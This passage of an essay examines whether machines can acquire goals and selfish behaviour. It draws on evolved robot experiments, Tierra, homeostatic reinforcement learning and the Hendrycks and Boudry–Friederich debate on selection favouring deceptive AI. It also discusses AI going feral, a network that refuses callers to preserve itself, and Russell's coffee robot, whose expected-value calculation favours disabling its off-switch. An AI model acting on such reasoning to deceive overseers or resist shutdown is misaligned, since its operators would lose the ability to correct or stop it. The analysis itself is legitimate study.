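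Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, followed this change generation by generation. They used unrelated robots that competed individually, again in 100 groups of ten, in 20 runs of 500 generations. The controllers now had 33 connections. They measured how well blue light indicated the direction of the food, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score peaked at 0.12 in generation 16, then fell sharply as the robots evolved to show less light near the food. From generation 52 onwards, the robots were less likely to light up near the food than near the poison.

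The robots never all stopped lighting up near the food. In the last ten generations, 61.5 per cent never did so, but 11.2 per cent did so more than half the time. As the light became a poorer guide to the food, other robots responded to it less, so a robot lost less by giving away its position. Selection against lighting up became too weak to remove it. The hoarding birds' advantage might shrink in the same way if hardly any birds still listened for calls.

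*Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots*, a later experiment by Mitri, Floreano and Keller, used groups of eight robots and varied how closely they were related, with five levels from unrelated to identical and 30 populations at each level. The robots always competed as individuals, but their signals became more reliable and their scores rose as relatedness increased. Unrelated robots found less food than robots that couldn't see blue light.

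These robots' scores depended on time spent at the food and the poison, not on secrecy. The robots evolved to hide the food because they were competing for it with non-relatives. Changing who competed with whom produced helpful robots with controllers of exactly the same size. A controller in the 2007 experiment took up 240 bits, about as much as 30 typed letters. So the number of parts can't explain selfish behaviour, and a system with few parts can behave selfishly.

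### Parasites in Tierra

The robots still depended on an experimenter to score them. Around 1990, the ecologist Thomas Ray removed that dependence when he built Tierra, a simulated computer in which programs competed for memory and processing time. He didn't rank the programs or give them a task. He started with a program of 80 instructions that only copied itself. Copying sometimes introduced errors, and when the memory filled up, a routine called the "reaper" deleted programs, generally starting with the oldest.

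Parasites soon evolved. One had only 45 instructions because it had lost its copying instructions and used those of a neighbouring program. It had less to copy, so it could reproduce faster, and its offspring took up memory that the neighbour's offspring could have used. Some programs then evolved resistance to parasites, and others evolved to capture a parasite's processing time and use it to copy themselves.

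Tierra is a better test than the robots of whether selfish behaviour can arise without anyone choosing it, although Ray wrote the rules that made memory scarce and copying imperfect. It also shows that selection can reduce complexity, since the parasite was little more than half the length of its host. The parasites could never replace the other programs entirely, because they couldn't reproduce without a host.

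### Are neurons selfish?

Some theorists think the parts of a brain compete with each other, which is a puzzle for anyone who thinks selfishness needs competition between whole creatures. In *Competition in the brain*, Dennett (2008) describes how he came to think the parts compete. He used to think of the mind as a committee of simpler and simpler workers, the simplest of which a machine could replace. He still thought a machine could replace a single nerve cell, but he no longer thought the cells were like the parts of a computer.

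Every circuit in a computer gets enough electricity whether or not it does anything useful, and a scheduler shares out processing time in an orderly way. Dennett suggests that this is the real reason people feel a computer could never care about anything. Silicon might be as good a material for caring as flesh, but a computer's "internal economy has no built-in risks or opportunities". Similarly, a relay in a telephone exchange gets current from the exchange's power supply even if all its calls fail.

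Dennett thinks nerve cells have to compete for energy and raw materials, as their single-celled ancestors did. Those that form better connections and gain more influence in the brain do better. He doesn't think they are conscious in any rich sense and compares them to yeast. Unlike cancer cells, nerve cells still cooperate, because they compete to stay active rather than to multiply.

This raises an objection, because most nerve cells never divide after they form and so have no generations over which selfishness could build up. Many die while the brain is developing, but this allows only a little selection. Suppose 1 per cent of the cells are hoarders, half of all the cells die, and every hoarder survives. Hoarders would then make up only 2 per cent of the remaining cells, and none would have offspring.

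Dennett can reply that the cells inherited their competitive habits rather than evolving them within one lifetime. But their ancestors have belonged to bodies for hundreds of millions of years, and the cells in a body are nearly identical genetically. Those conditions favoured helping in the robot experiments, so this history should have weakened selfish habits, except where they benefited the whole animal.

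Selection might have more effect on the connections between nerve cells, because a brain keeps forming and losing them. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) reports that a child's brain produces far more connections than it keeps, and cites theories that treat each connection as a self-interested agent. It also compares this pruning with the training of artificial neural networks, which strengthens the connections that reduce error. But the designer of an artificial network chooses the measure of error that determines which connections survive, so the process is closer to selective breeding than to natural selection.

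Even if nerve cells were selfish, that wouldn't necessarily explain why people have goals. A charity can work to help others even if all its employees want higher salaries, and a mugger's nerve cells presumably compete no harder than a nurse's. Dennett's suggestion that a computer's parts have nothing to gain or lose is more useful. It applies the stake test to the parts instead of the whole.

### Hendrycks on competing AI systems

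The debate about AI is partly about whether its development resembles Tierra or a kennel. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, thinks that it will increasingly resemble the former. In his view it already meets Lewontin's conditions, because there are many AI systems, some succeed better than others, and developers copy features of the successful ones. He then argues as follows:

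1. Natural selection may be a dominant force in AI development.
2. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.
3. The most influential AI agents are therefore likely to be selfish.

He imagines companies giving their AI agents goals along with limits on how to pursue them. A careful company tells its agent not to break the law, while a careless one tells its agent not to get caught. The careless company's agent can do everything the other can and more, so it will tend to perform better. Rivals copy the careless company or lose business. Companies also gradually stop checking their agents' work, because checking is slow and the agents seldom seem to need it. The whole population of agents could therefore become more deceptive and power-seeking without any company wanting that.

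Hendrycks also expects the process to be fast, because AI systems might go through several generations in a few minutes. At one generation a minute, a hoarding variant with a 5 per cent advantage would grow from 1 per cent to 99 per cent of the population in a little over three hours.

His argument depends on what counts as selfish. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates it, calls traits selfish if they expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans. One of its examples is an AI that helps people build more intelligent AIs that happen to be harder to understand. But automatic telephone exchanges also gained influence at the expense of humans, since they replaced thousands of operators and few people can follow everything that happens inside them. If that is enough to make something selfish, the telephone network was selfish too, and we can no longer learn much from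 the argument about how AI systems will choose.

The more worrying parts of Hendrycks's argument concern deception and resistance to being switched off. These behaviors would be selfish in the relevant sense if they kept a system going while harming people. The question is whether competition between companies selects for them.

### Domestication

In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but object that breeding spaniels does too. Dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs have more puppies than others, yet the result is usually a friendly animal, because breeders don't let vicious dogs reproduce. Lewontin's conditions can be met whether people or the environment determine which variants do better. Hendrycks sets aside this difference between artificial and natural selection on the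 grounds that it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich reply that it is crucial to whether selection produces selfishness.

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith proposes that a process can be more or less Darwinian. He places populations in a "Darwinian space", with a dimension for each feature that can vary, such as how accurately offspring copy their parents and how far success depends on an individual's own characteristics rather than luck. Bacteria evolving resistance to a drug would be near the centre of the Darwinian region. Empires are near the edge because they grow and compete but don't have offspring. Most computer viruses are also near the edge because they copy themselves but don't mutate.

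Boudry and Friederich think AI development is also some way from the centre. Engineers often redesign a system in large leaps, whereas most genetic changes are small. Companies borrow ideas from their rivals, so lineages mix. Most importantly, people with foresight choose which systems to build, release or abandon. Biologists usually classify an animal as domesticated if humans control its reproduction. By that test, AI systems are more domesticated than house cats, most of which choose their own mates.

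Domestication doesn't make something safe: people have bred dogs for fighting, and an army might develop AI weapons because they kill efficiently. But the army would want weapons that attack its enemies, not ones that put their own survival first. In a plain-language version of the argument, Boudry notes that breeders have never entirely removed the wolf from the dog, and that even placid cattle resist being slaughtered. Those instincts come from wild ancestors, which AI systems never had.

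Competition between companies doesn't change this, according to Boudry and Friederich, if customers and regulators reward safety. Airlines compete fiercely, and flying has become much safer. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing in 1988 led to expensive settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate, because it has many more uses than an aeroplane and engineers understand it less well. But they point out that farmers bred crops successfully for thousands of years without knowing about DNA, although some of their potatoes were poisonous.

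*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) agrees with Boudry and Friederich. It argues that AI tends to become submissive or sycophantic, the opposite of selfish, because people select it for usefulness. According to the paper, the greater danger is a chatbot that agrees with people's unrealistic beliefs and makes them more extreme.

That danger is partly at odds with the domestication argument. Suppose a chatbot wins customers by flattering them, the company trains the next version to do the same, and the flattery leads customers to make worse decisions. The flattery then spreads because people like it, even though it harms them. This resembles a selfish gene more than a selfish motive, but it shows that breeding for what people like can still produce something that is bad for them.

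### What a breeder can't see

Boudry and Friederich quote Charles Darwin's remark that "Man can act only on external and visible characters". A breeder can remove hoarders only if their hoarding is visible. This limit suggests the best objection to the domestication argument, which is that selection might favour AI systems whose selfishness doesn't show.

Boudry and Friederich consider an intelligent system that works out what its developers are looking for and conceals its true aims. They answer that such a system would already have to be selfish, so the argument risks being circular. For the process to be Darwinian, selfishness would also have to build up gradually over many generations without the developers noticing and stopping it, and Boudry and Friederich know of no compelling reason to expect this.

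The charge of circularity seems hasty. The unrelated robots began with random wiring and no aims to conceal, yet they evolved deceptive signals because some happened to light up in places that misled the others. Something similar could happen with a human selector. Suppose that 1 in 100 of the hoarding birds looks like a sharer, and that its young inherit this. In each generation, the breeder removes a tenth of the other hoarders but none of the disguised ones. The visible hoarders almost disappear, while the disguised ones, without trying to deceive the breeder, grow from 1 bird in 10,000 to 99 per cent of the population in about 283 generations.

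Harris reaches a comparable result in his model of AI systems that design their own successors. Humans control fitness by deciding how much computing power each system's successors receive, but don't control which successors it designs. Fitness doesn't have to rise over time, but it will reach the highest achievable level if it has an upper limit and every system has at least some minimum chance of producing a line of successors just like itself. If deceiving the human evaluators adds to fitness on top of genuine ability, evolution then favours both. Harris avoids attributing intentions to the programs, so the deception doesn't have to start from a selfish motive.

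This is a mathematical result about a simplified world, in which the AI systems don't communicate or adjust their designs in response to what humans do. It shows what would happen if deception gave systems an advantage, but not how often it does. Harris suggests reducing the risk by having systems compete on well-defined tasks with objective results, instead of letting people judge them. That would probably help where such tasks exist, but some skills, such as giving tactful advice, are hard to test objectively.

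*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) emphasises how accurately people can reward helpful systems. In its model, behaviour that benefits humans reduces an AI system's reproduction in the short term, but humans can make up for this by giving helpful systems more resources or restoring them after failures. Selection can then favour a mixture of helpful and self-directed behaviour. If humans are too inaccurate in choosing which systems to reward, selection favours no helpful behaviour. The bird breeder has a similar threshold, since hoarding declines only if she removes more than about 1 hoarder in 21.

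Hendrycks and his critics therefore disagree more about whether people can detect selfish behaviour in AI systems than about evolution. The airline example works because a crash is obvious to everyone. If an AI system's selfish behaviour were equally obvious, companies could breed it out, as Boudry and Friederich expect, but human control over reproduction offers much less protection when nobody can detect the behaviour.

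### Going feral

Domesticated animals go feral when they escape and start choosing their own mates. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI systems could go feral in a similar way if they began to copy themselves without human supervision, as computer viruses do. If the copies also varied and competed for computing time and money, blind selection would take over, and the systems might well evolve to seek dominance and resist being switched off. They agree with Hendrycks about what would happen under these conditions. In the 2026 essay *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don't)*, Boudry still holds that we shouldn't expect AI systems to develop a survival instinct unless we expose them to this kind of selection.

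The computer scientist Pedro Domingos imagined an army trying to breed the ultimate soldier. It builds a robot factory in a huge walled jungle and lets millions of robots fight for control of it. The winners use the factory to make more robots like themselves. This setup is much like Tierra with weapons, and few people would expect it to produce gentle robots.

AI systems that escaped human control wouldn't necessarily undergo blind selection. Boudry and Friederich think a superintelligent system would be more likely to plan its own improvements than to leave them to chance. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) gives this some support. It compares Darwinian evolution, in which inherited behaviour is fixed, with Lamarckian evolution and with "agent-directed" evolution, in which AI systems take control of the process. When learning is effective enough, agent-directed evolution adapts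 fastest in the long run and Darwinian evolution slowest. Darwinian selection is especially slow when the best behaviour starts out rare. Hoarders that began as one bird in a million would need 378 generations to make up 99 per cent of the population, twice as many as if they had begun at 1 per cent.

However fast the systems adapt, the direction would depend on the standard they use to judge new designs. A system that got its standard from careful breeders might preserve their preferences by directing its own evolution, but if it had already become selfish, the same foresight would make it more efficient at being selfish.

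### From selfish behaviour to agency

An evolved robot can behave selfishly even though it has nothing to lose. The "food" in the arena was a lamp over a piece of paper, and a robot that never found it kept running until the end of the trial. Failure only made the researchers less likely to copy its genes. The robots were therefore under survival pressure without being precarious. By the stake test, finding food wasn't their own goal, just as catching blocks wasn't the animats' goal.

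The programs in Tierra come closer, because Ray didn't score them. A program that failed to copy itself left nothing behind once the reaper had deleted it. But the programs did nothing to maintain themselves while they existed. The simulated computer stored them, protected their memory and ran their instructions, so they would fail Barandiaran and colleagues' condition of individuality. Anyone who thinks a history of selection is enough to give a thing its own goals has to accept that a parasite with 45 instructions had its own goals. That isn't absurd, but it makes agency much easier to attain than most people who use the telephone argument have in mind.

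Selection also isn't the only way to get the behaviour. Floreano and colleagues loaded evolved controllers into real robots, which behaved like the simulated ones even though the real robots had never competed for anything. Someone who typed in the same 240 bits by hand would get the same result. Selection is useful because typing bits at random would almost never produce a good controller. But an engineer who wanted a robot to hide its food could write a single rule that switches off the blue light whenever the robot reaches the food, instead of running 500 generations of selection.

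## Needs and goals in machines that never had to survive

An engineer can write one rule that makes a robot hide its food, but the robot still won't need the food. To give a machine a need, the engineer has to make whether the machine keeps running depend on what it does. William Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist in Bristol, tried this in the late 1940s with two small robots, Elmer and Elsie, which he called tortoises. Each had just two electronic valves that served as nerve cells.

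### Grey Walter's tortoises

Walter kept the tortoises simple on purpose. He had concluded that a working model of the brain, with ten billion units, would be too large and expensive and would use too much power. According to Holland's *The first biologically inspired robots*, he therefore asked whether a brain's abilities might depend less on the number of its cells than on the richness of their connections. A single cell can only be on or off, but by Walter's count two cells have seven modes. Both can be inactive, either can act alone, both can act independently, either can drive the other, or each can drive the other at the same time.

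Walter (1953), in *The Design of M. Speculatrix*, lists the other working parts: a light-sensitive cell, a switch that closed when something knocked the shell, a driving motor and a steering motor. In the dark, the steering motor kept turning the front wheel and the light cell together, so the tortoise wandered in loops and scanned the room. A moderate light stopped the steering, and the tortoise drove towards the light at full speed. A bright light started the steering again at half speed, which made the tortoise swerve away. If it hit an obstacle, it alternately turned and pushed, and didn't respond to lights until it got free.

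The motors made a great difference to how lifelike the tortoise seemed. In *The Development and Significance of Cybernetics*, Walter recalled that with only its eye and its skin it was "no more lifelike than a telephone", because it did nothing until something stimulated it.

The tortoise "fed" by means of a quirk in its circuit:

1. When the battery was full, the 20-watt lamp in the tortoise's hutch had the effect of a bright light, so the tortoise turned away.
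2. As the battery ran down, the valves amplified the signal from the light cell less. The same lamp then had the effect of a moderate light, and the tortoise drove into the hutch.
3. A charger in the hutch cut off the motors until the battery was full.
4. The lamp then repelled the tortoise again, and it left.

Holland found no record that this whole cycle ever worked. A BBC newsreel said that Elsie ran home to her kennel when her batteries began to fail, but Holland thinks somebody had almost certainly disabled her steering to produce the straight run in the film. Walter admitted that most of the tortoises would run out of energy if left alone. After the lamp set fire to the original hutch, he built another with a lamp but never fitted a new charger.

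Even if the recharging cycle had worked perfectly, no part of the tortoise would have measured the battery or compared its charge with a target. A low battery only made the lamp less repellent. If Walter had moved the charger across the room and left the lamp where it was, a tortoise with a failing battery would still have gone to the lamp and stopped there. The tortoise needed power but hardly had a goal of getting it. A hungry cat, by contrast, will start to look elsewhere if it finds its bowl empty several days running.

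### Reward as a fall in drive

A program can use reinforcement learning to work out where to find what it needs. It tries different actions, receives a score called a reward, and comes to favour the actions that bring the most reward over time. An engineer usually decides what earns a reward. In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, Keramati and Gutkin (2014) proposed that an animal's reward comes from the state of its body.

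Homeostasis is the process by which a body keeps its temperature, blood sugar and so on within narrow limits. Each of these variables has a set point, which is its ideal value. Keramati and Gutkin define drive as the distance between the body's current state and its set points:

*D* = (|*h*₁\* − *h*₁|^*n* + |*h*₂\* − *h*₂|^*n* + …)^(1/*m*)

Here, *h*₁ is the present value of one variable and *h*₁\* is its set point, and *m* and *n* control the shape of the curve. The reward for an action is the fall in drive that it produces:

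reward = *D* before − *D* after

With one variable, and with *m* and *n* both equal to 1, drive is the distance from the set point. If an animal has a set point of 37 degrees and a temperature of 35, its drive is 2. Warming up to 36 reduces the drive to 1 and gives a reward of 1. Cooling to 34 raises the drive to 3 and gives a reward of −1.

In this simple version, warming by one degree is as rewarding for a slightly chilly animal as for a freezing one. Keramati and Gutkin get closer to real behaviour by making *n* greater than *m*, and *m* greater than 1. If *n* is 4 and *m* is 2, the drive for a single variable is the square of the distance. Warming from 35 to 36 then gives a reward of 4 − 1 = 3, while warming from 33 to 34 gives 16 − 9 = 7. This fits experiments in which hungrier rats worked harder for food.

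The same curve makes caution the better choice. An animal that stays at 35 degrees has a drive of 4. If it takes a gamble that is equally likely to leave it at 37 or at 33, its average temperature is still 35, but its average drive is 8.

In the formula, one need can also reduce the reward for meeting another. Suppose a drink reduces an animal's distance from its water set point from 2 to 1. If thirst is its only need, the reward is 3. If the animal is also 3 units short of food, the reward is about 0.8, because hunger accounts for most of the drive. Keramati and Gutkin cite evidence that hunger suppresses sexual behaviour and that calcium shortage reduces an animal's appetite for phosphorus.

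They also proved that an animal that gets as much reward as possible will keep its body as close as possible to its set points, provided that it gives later rewards less weight. Suppose, using the simple version of drive, that two animals start at 35 degrees. One cools to 34, the other warms to 36, and both then return to 35. Without the weighting, each gains 1 and loses 1, so their totals are equal, even though the animal that cooled was further from its set point. If the later step counts for 10 per cent less, the animal that cooled has a total of −0.1 and the one that warmed has +0.1.

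### How well the model fits animals

Alcohol lowers body temperature. In one experiment that Keramati and Gutkin describe, animals received a daily injection of alcohol after a distinctive signal. Their temperature dropped significantly on the first day, but the drop gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day, the signal came without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. They had learned to start warming themselves at the signal, before their temperature dropped.

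A thermostat starts heating only after the room gets cold. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated animal received a signal before each dose of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, and could either start warming itself at the signal or do nothing. It learned to start warming because this kept it closer to its set point over the whole day. When the signal came without the alcohol, it overheated, as real animals had.

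In another experiment, thirsty animals learned to press a key for water. The key then stopped working, and a new key delivered water into the mouths of one group and directly into the stomachs of the other. Only the first group began using the new key, and they pressed it less as their thirst faded. Water delivered to the stomach would have met the second group's need just as well. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain uses taste to estimate how much a drink will help, rather than waiting for digestion.

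Keramati and Gutkin's simulation reproduced both groups' behaviour, but the result for the stomach group is less impressive. They had assumed that an animal estimates the value of water it can't taste as zero, so the simulated animal had no reason to press the key. The alcohol result is better evidence because the simulated animal had to discover the useful response for itself.

No animal can learn from experience that a body temperature of 45 degrees is deadly, so Keramati and Gutkin tested whether learners could avoid such extremes without knowledge supplied by evolution. They simulated 100,000 learners that knew nothing at first and started 30 units from their set point. At every step, a learner could move one unit up or down. A long run in the wrong direction was unlikely by chance, and whenever a learner returned to an earlier state, it was less likely to repeat the step that had made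 things worse. After 1,500 steps, the learners' average state had settled at the set point, and none of them had ever been more than 61 units away.

None of these learners needed ancestors that had died from mistakes of their own, but no state in the simulation was fatal. If a distance of 50 units had been fatal, at least one learner would have died.

Keramati and Gutkin also gave the learners their set point, rather than leaving them to discover it. They suggest that in animals, evolution determines the set point and the values of *m* and *n*. In their model, learning can therefore replace inherited behaviour, but something else has to supply the set point that guides the learning.

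### Man and Damasio's vulnerable robots

Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio wanted that standard to come from the machine's own body. Researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), Man and Damasio ask "whose goals?" They answer that an intelligent agent should have an overriding goal of preserving itself, as living things do.

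Man and Damasio looked to soft robotics, which uses flexible materials instead of rigid metal. A steel gripper can squeeze a broken bottle without being damaged. A robot with a soft skin full of sensors could cut itself, detect the cut and learn to handle glass differently. Because its body could be damaged, it would have a reason to be careful that had nothing to do with the bottle's owner. According to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, Man and Damasio also hoped that such machines would develop an "artificial equivalent of feeling". But a robot could have a stake in avoiding damage without feeling anything, so the argument about goals doesn't depend on that hope.

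Experimenters have tried parts of this idea, including some before Man and Damasio proposed it. *Cognition-inspired homeostasis can balance conflicting needs in robots* (2018) describes a robot with limits on its charge and temperature. Its charge started at 5.0, and its controller signalled a need whenever the charge fell below 2.5. The robot did a simple task without running low. But the experimenters simulated the charge, because they might have lost their data if a real battery had gone flat, so the robot was never in danger of stopping.

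*Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (2021) makes simulated creatures more like organisms by having their internal state change even when they do nothing, so they can't reach their set point and stay there. They also have to rest when they are too tired to act, and they learn from experience how their bodies respond to different actions.

*Need is All You Need* (Man, Damasio and Neven, 2022) reports the clearest test of whether vulnerability helps a learner. The test used a neural network that recognised handwritten digits, not a robot. Some digits stimulated the network and others inhibited it, which changed how fast it learned. Its own classifications could therefore make it more or less able to learn from the next digit.

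The researchers then changed the meanings of the labels over time, as if people gradually started to call a 3 a 7. The vulnerable network adapted better than an ordinary one, especially when the meanings changed fastest, and it also did better when the rate of change varied. This gives engineers a good reason to make a learner vulnerable if the world keeps changing. But the network risked only its speed of learning, and its accuracy mattered to whoever wanted the digits read.

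### Goals that come from feedback

The philosopher Patrick Butlin argues that a machine can have goals of its own without a vulnerable body if it learns by reinforcement, because feedback shapes what its behaviour is for. A lift controller sends the nearest car because an engineer wrote that rule. By contrast, a program learning to play a maze game might start by moving at random and get points for reaching the exit. After thousands of games, it picks up a key whenever it sees one, although nobody wrote a rule about keys. It does this because the key opens a door on the way to the exit, and picking it up has led to points in the past, so we can say that the program picks up keys in order to get out.

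The behaviour acquired its purpose during the program's own history, without any ancestors. Dretske similarly suggested that Dennett's robot could acquire meanings of its own during its years of service.

But the argument makes agency quite common. Q-routing is a form of reinforcement learning, and its nodes learned to send packets across the top of the grid because those packets arrived sooner. By the same reasoning, the nodes seem to have had a goal of their own. A supporter of the argument could accept this and say the nodes had a very simple kind of agency. But then a communications network has already had goals of its own, so the telephone network argument needs a different example.

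Learning may also fail to explain where goals come from. Gomila and Müller hold that what a cognitive system learns must be meaningful to it in relation to its own goals. If they are right, the system needs some goals before it starts learning. For example, the maze program can learn that keys are useful only because points already count as success.

### Survival as one goal among others

In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) argue that survival is just a difficult goal that lasts a long time in a complicated and changing world. They think an equally demanding goal in a rich enough digital world could call for as much intelligence. Intelligence can seem to depend on the effort to survive because every intelligent creature we know of has a body to keep alive.

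One example is a language model that has to earn a certain amount of money by a deadline. It can browse the Internet, write programs, and keep notes in files. A human helper verifies accounts and transfers money but contributes no ideas. The model might sell bug fixes for other people's software, compare its earnings from different kinds of work, and do more of whatever pays best.

This is a reasonable argument about intelligence, but it explains little about having goals of one's own, because the human helper in the example sets the goal. Ma and Narayanan wouldn't see this as a problem, because they regard the ability to create new goals as a human trait rather than a requirement for intelligence. They allow that an "uncaring computer algorithm" that only follows instructions could be intelligent.

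The example also assumes that computing power and energy are plentiful and that the model can run at almost no cost, so the model has no needs. If it misses its target, it can try again next month, whereas an animal that fails to survive can't try again. Survival may be one goal among others as a test of intelligence, but failing to survive has a different kind of consequence.

### If the reward came from outside

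An obvious objection to both arguments is that somebody else chose the reward. An engineer decided that the exit was worth points, and the human helper decided that the language model should earn money. The machine is pursuing someone else's goal, however clever its methods. This is also Jaeger's view of algorithms.

In this simple form, the objection also excludes animals, since a cat didn't choose its hunger either. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil make a similar comparison with "self-driving laboratories", in which an AI system designs experiments and robots carry them out. People still prescribe what such a laboratory does, but an organism's particular nature also directs how it tries to survive.

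A better form of the objection is that a machine's reward, unlike an animal's, can't be wrong by its own standard. Saccharin tastes sweet but contains no calories. Keramati and Gutkin explain animals' liking for it as an overestimate of how much it will reduce their hunger. The reward is then wrong by the animal's own standard, because an animal that ate only saccharin would starve. Similarly, an animal whose temperature set point rose to 45 degrees might reach that temperature, but it would die.

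The maze program has no such standard. If a mistyped minus sign caused it to learn to avoid the exit, it would be no worse off, like the telephone network with its objective reversed.

This objection is a bigger problem for Butlin's argument than for Man and Damasio's. Feedback explains how picking up keys came to have a purpose, but not why escaping the maze should matter to the program. A soft-skinned robot that earned points for cutting itself would destroy its body, however high its score, so its body would provide a standard for judging the reward wrong. But this applies only if the robot is at risk of real damage, and the robot with the simulated battery never was.

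A defender of Butlin could argue that the hunger striker's goal was her own even though it destroyed her body, so perhaps a machine's goals don't have to serve its body either. But the hunger striker had needs and gave something up by putting them second, whereas the maze program gives up nothing whether it escapes or stays inside.

### A telephone network with an energy store

We can now give a telephone network a need and see whether it makes selfish choices. Suppose it has an energy store with a set point of 100 units. A call uses one unit of energy per link, so a direct call uses one unit and a detour uses two. Solar panels slowly refill the store.

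The network also needs a reason to connect calls, since each one lowers the store. Keramati and Gutkin's account of overeating suggests how to supply it. They explain why people keep eating very tasty food when they are no longer hungry by adding a term, *T*, to the reward, which doesn't depend on drive:

reward = *D* before − *D* after + *T*

For the network, *T* is the value of connecting a call. Suppose the engineers set it at 50 and have the network refuse any call that would bring a negative reward.

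If drive is simply the distance from the set point, the amount of energy in the store doesn't affect the network's choices. A direct call counts as a loss of 1 and a detour as a loss of 2, whether the store is nearly full or nearly empty. Both losses are far below 50, so the network keeps connecting calls until it runs out of energy.

The result changes if drive is the square of the distance, as in the example with *n* = 4 and *m* = 2. If the store is *d* units below its set point, a direct call raises drive by:

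(*d* + 1)² − *d*² = 2*d* + 1

A detour raises it by 4*d* + 4. The network refuses a call when the rise is greater than 50.

| Energy in store | Rise in drive from a direct call | Rise in drive from a detour | Calls the network connects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 4 | All |
| 89 | 23 | 48 | All |
| 88 | 25 | 52 | Direct calls only |
| 76 | 49 | 100 | Direct calls only |
| 75 | 51 | 104 | None |

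As the store runs down, the network gives up detours first and then direct calls, and it keeps about three-quarters of its energy for itself. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) mentions the idea that a change in a creature's internal state may lead it to avoid experiences it would otherwise find rewarding. A call is worth 49 to this network when the store is full, but −1 when it is down to 75. These thresholds reflect only the immediate reward. A network that also learned to look ahead might start refusing calls earlier or later, depending on how fast the panels refilled the store.

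An energy reserve could benefit the callers, since it lets more people get through tomorrow. To separate their interests from the network's, suppose the company will scrap the whole system at midnight. The callers would do best if the network used all its energy before then, but it would still refuse their calls at 75 units. This choice is selfish in the behavioural sense, because it favours the network's continuation over the callers' interests. The network makes it without any evolutionary history and with very little added complexity.

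It is still an open question whether the network is choosing for itself. The engineers could make it spend energy on calls much more readily by changing *T*. A direct call raises drive by at most 199, when it takes the last unit in the store. If the engineers set *T* at 200 for emergency calls, the network would use its last unit to connect one. If they set *T* at zero for every call, the network would refuse them all and keep a full store. Connecting calls is therefore still an assigned goal, and the network would have more energy if it never connected anyone.

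The goal of keeping the store full is less straightforward. Walter observed that the float in a water cistern and the water level control each other. We can't tell from this loop alone which one is there for the sake of the other. The network's energy level and the calls limit each other in the same way. To find out whether the store is there for the sake of the network, we have to ask what happens when the store runs out.

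If the store is only a number in the routing program, nothing happens to the equipment when that number reaches zero. The exchanges still have mains power, and the engineers can reset the number to 100. Protecting the number is therefore only a second assigned goal, even though the network turns callers away to do it.

Suppose instead that the store is a real battery and the exchanges' only source of power, and that the network permanently loses everything it has learned about its routes if the battery goes flat. The engineers still chose the set point, but a bad choice could now harm the network. If they set it at 5 units, the battery might go flat during the first cloudy week. Staying charged would then be the network's own goal by the stake test, although a very limited one. The network would still fail Barandiaran and colleagues' condition of individuality, because technicians would have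 to make and replace its parts.

Even that limited goal depends on the network's situation. If a technician kept a spare battery and a copy of the learned routes, running out of energy would hardly harm the network. It would still refuse the same calls at the same energy levels, so nobody could tell from the refusals whether running out would harm it.

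## Self-preservation without a survival instinct

Engineers gave the network with the energy store something to protect. A machine might also protect itself without a built-in need or a history of natural selection, because it can't finish a job after someone switches it off.

### The 2019 debate

In the 2019 Scientific American article *Don't Fear the Terminator*, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argue that machines would have no wish to survive. They attribute the fear of an AI takeover to a confusion between intelligence and the drive to dominate. They compare intelligence to horns, which help an animal fight but don't make it want to. Animals got their survival instinct from natural selection, which AI never went through, so they argue that AI has no such instinct and can serve whatever goals we set.

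This is the third claim of the telephone network argument, applied to AI. The reasoning has a gap, because evolution may not be the only thing that can produce a survival instinct.

*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the Facebook discussion of the article, in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell suggested another source of self-preservation. He imagined a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person might switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that disables that person. The best plan for getting the coffee includes pressing the button, even though nobody gave the robot an instinct to survive or a desire for power.

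LeCun had five replies:

1. Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no more reason to preserve itself.
2. Designers would have to be very stupid to give a powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards.
3. They would also include a way to add new terms to the objective, much as education and laws shape what people do.
4. Even a very intelligent machine is physically vulnerable. A virus is far less intelligent than a person but can still kill one.
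5. A machine built only to stop a rogue machine would beat it, given similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones.

Only the reply about delivered coffee disputes that the robot has a reason to protect itself. The other replies are that people could remove that reason or defeat the robot. LeCun compared Russell's robot to a car without brakes, which would be dangerous but nobody would build.

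Russell answered that people already put the wrong objectives into powerful systems. Facebook, for example, had once tried to maximise clicks, and later stopped. LeCun saw this as an ordinary case of people noticing a problem and fixing it. The example doesn't settle much, because the dispute is about machines that might resist being changed, and Facebook's software had no way to do that.

Zador doubted that disabling a person would be the robot's best plan, since other people would retaliate. Russell replied that it was, in the problem as he had defined it. Yoshua Bengio, another AI researcher, thought the disagreement came down to whether people can give machines the right values. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of success, while Russell was not.

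Alexander Turner, who was trying to prove mathematical results on the subject at the time, later criticised both sides for arguing without clear definitions. He thought they should have specified an environment and the objectives a machine might plausibly have, then asked how likely it was that seeking power would be the best strategy. Russell had described a case in which self-protection is useful and Zador one in which it isn't, but neither could say which was more typical.

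### The coffee calculation

Suppose that a delivered coffee is worth 1 to the robot, that there is a 5 per cent chance of someone switching it off on the way, and that it can prevent this at a cost of 0.01. It might spend a few seconds locking the kitchen door, for example. The expected values are:

- Leave the door open: 0.95 × 1 = 0.95
- Lock the door: 1 − 0.01 = 0.99

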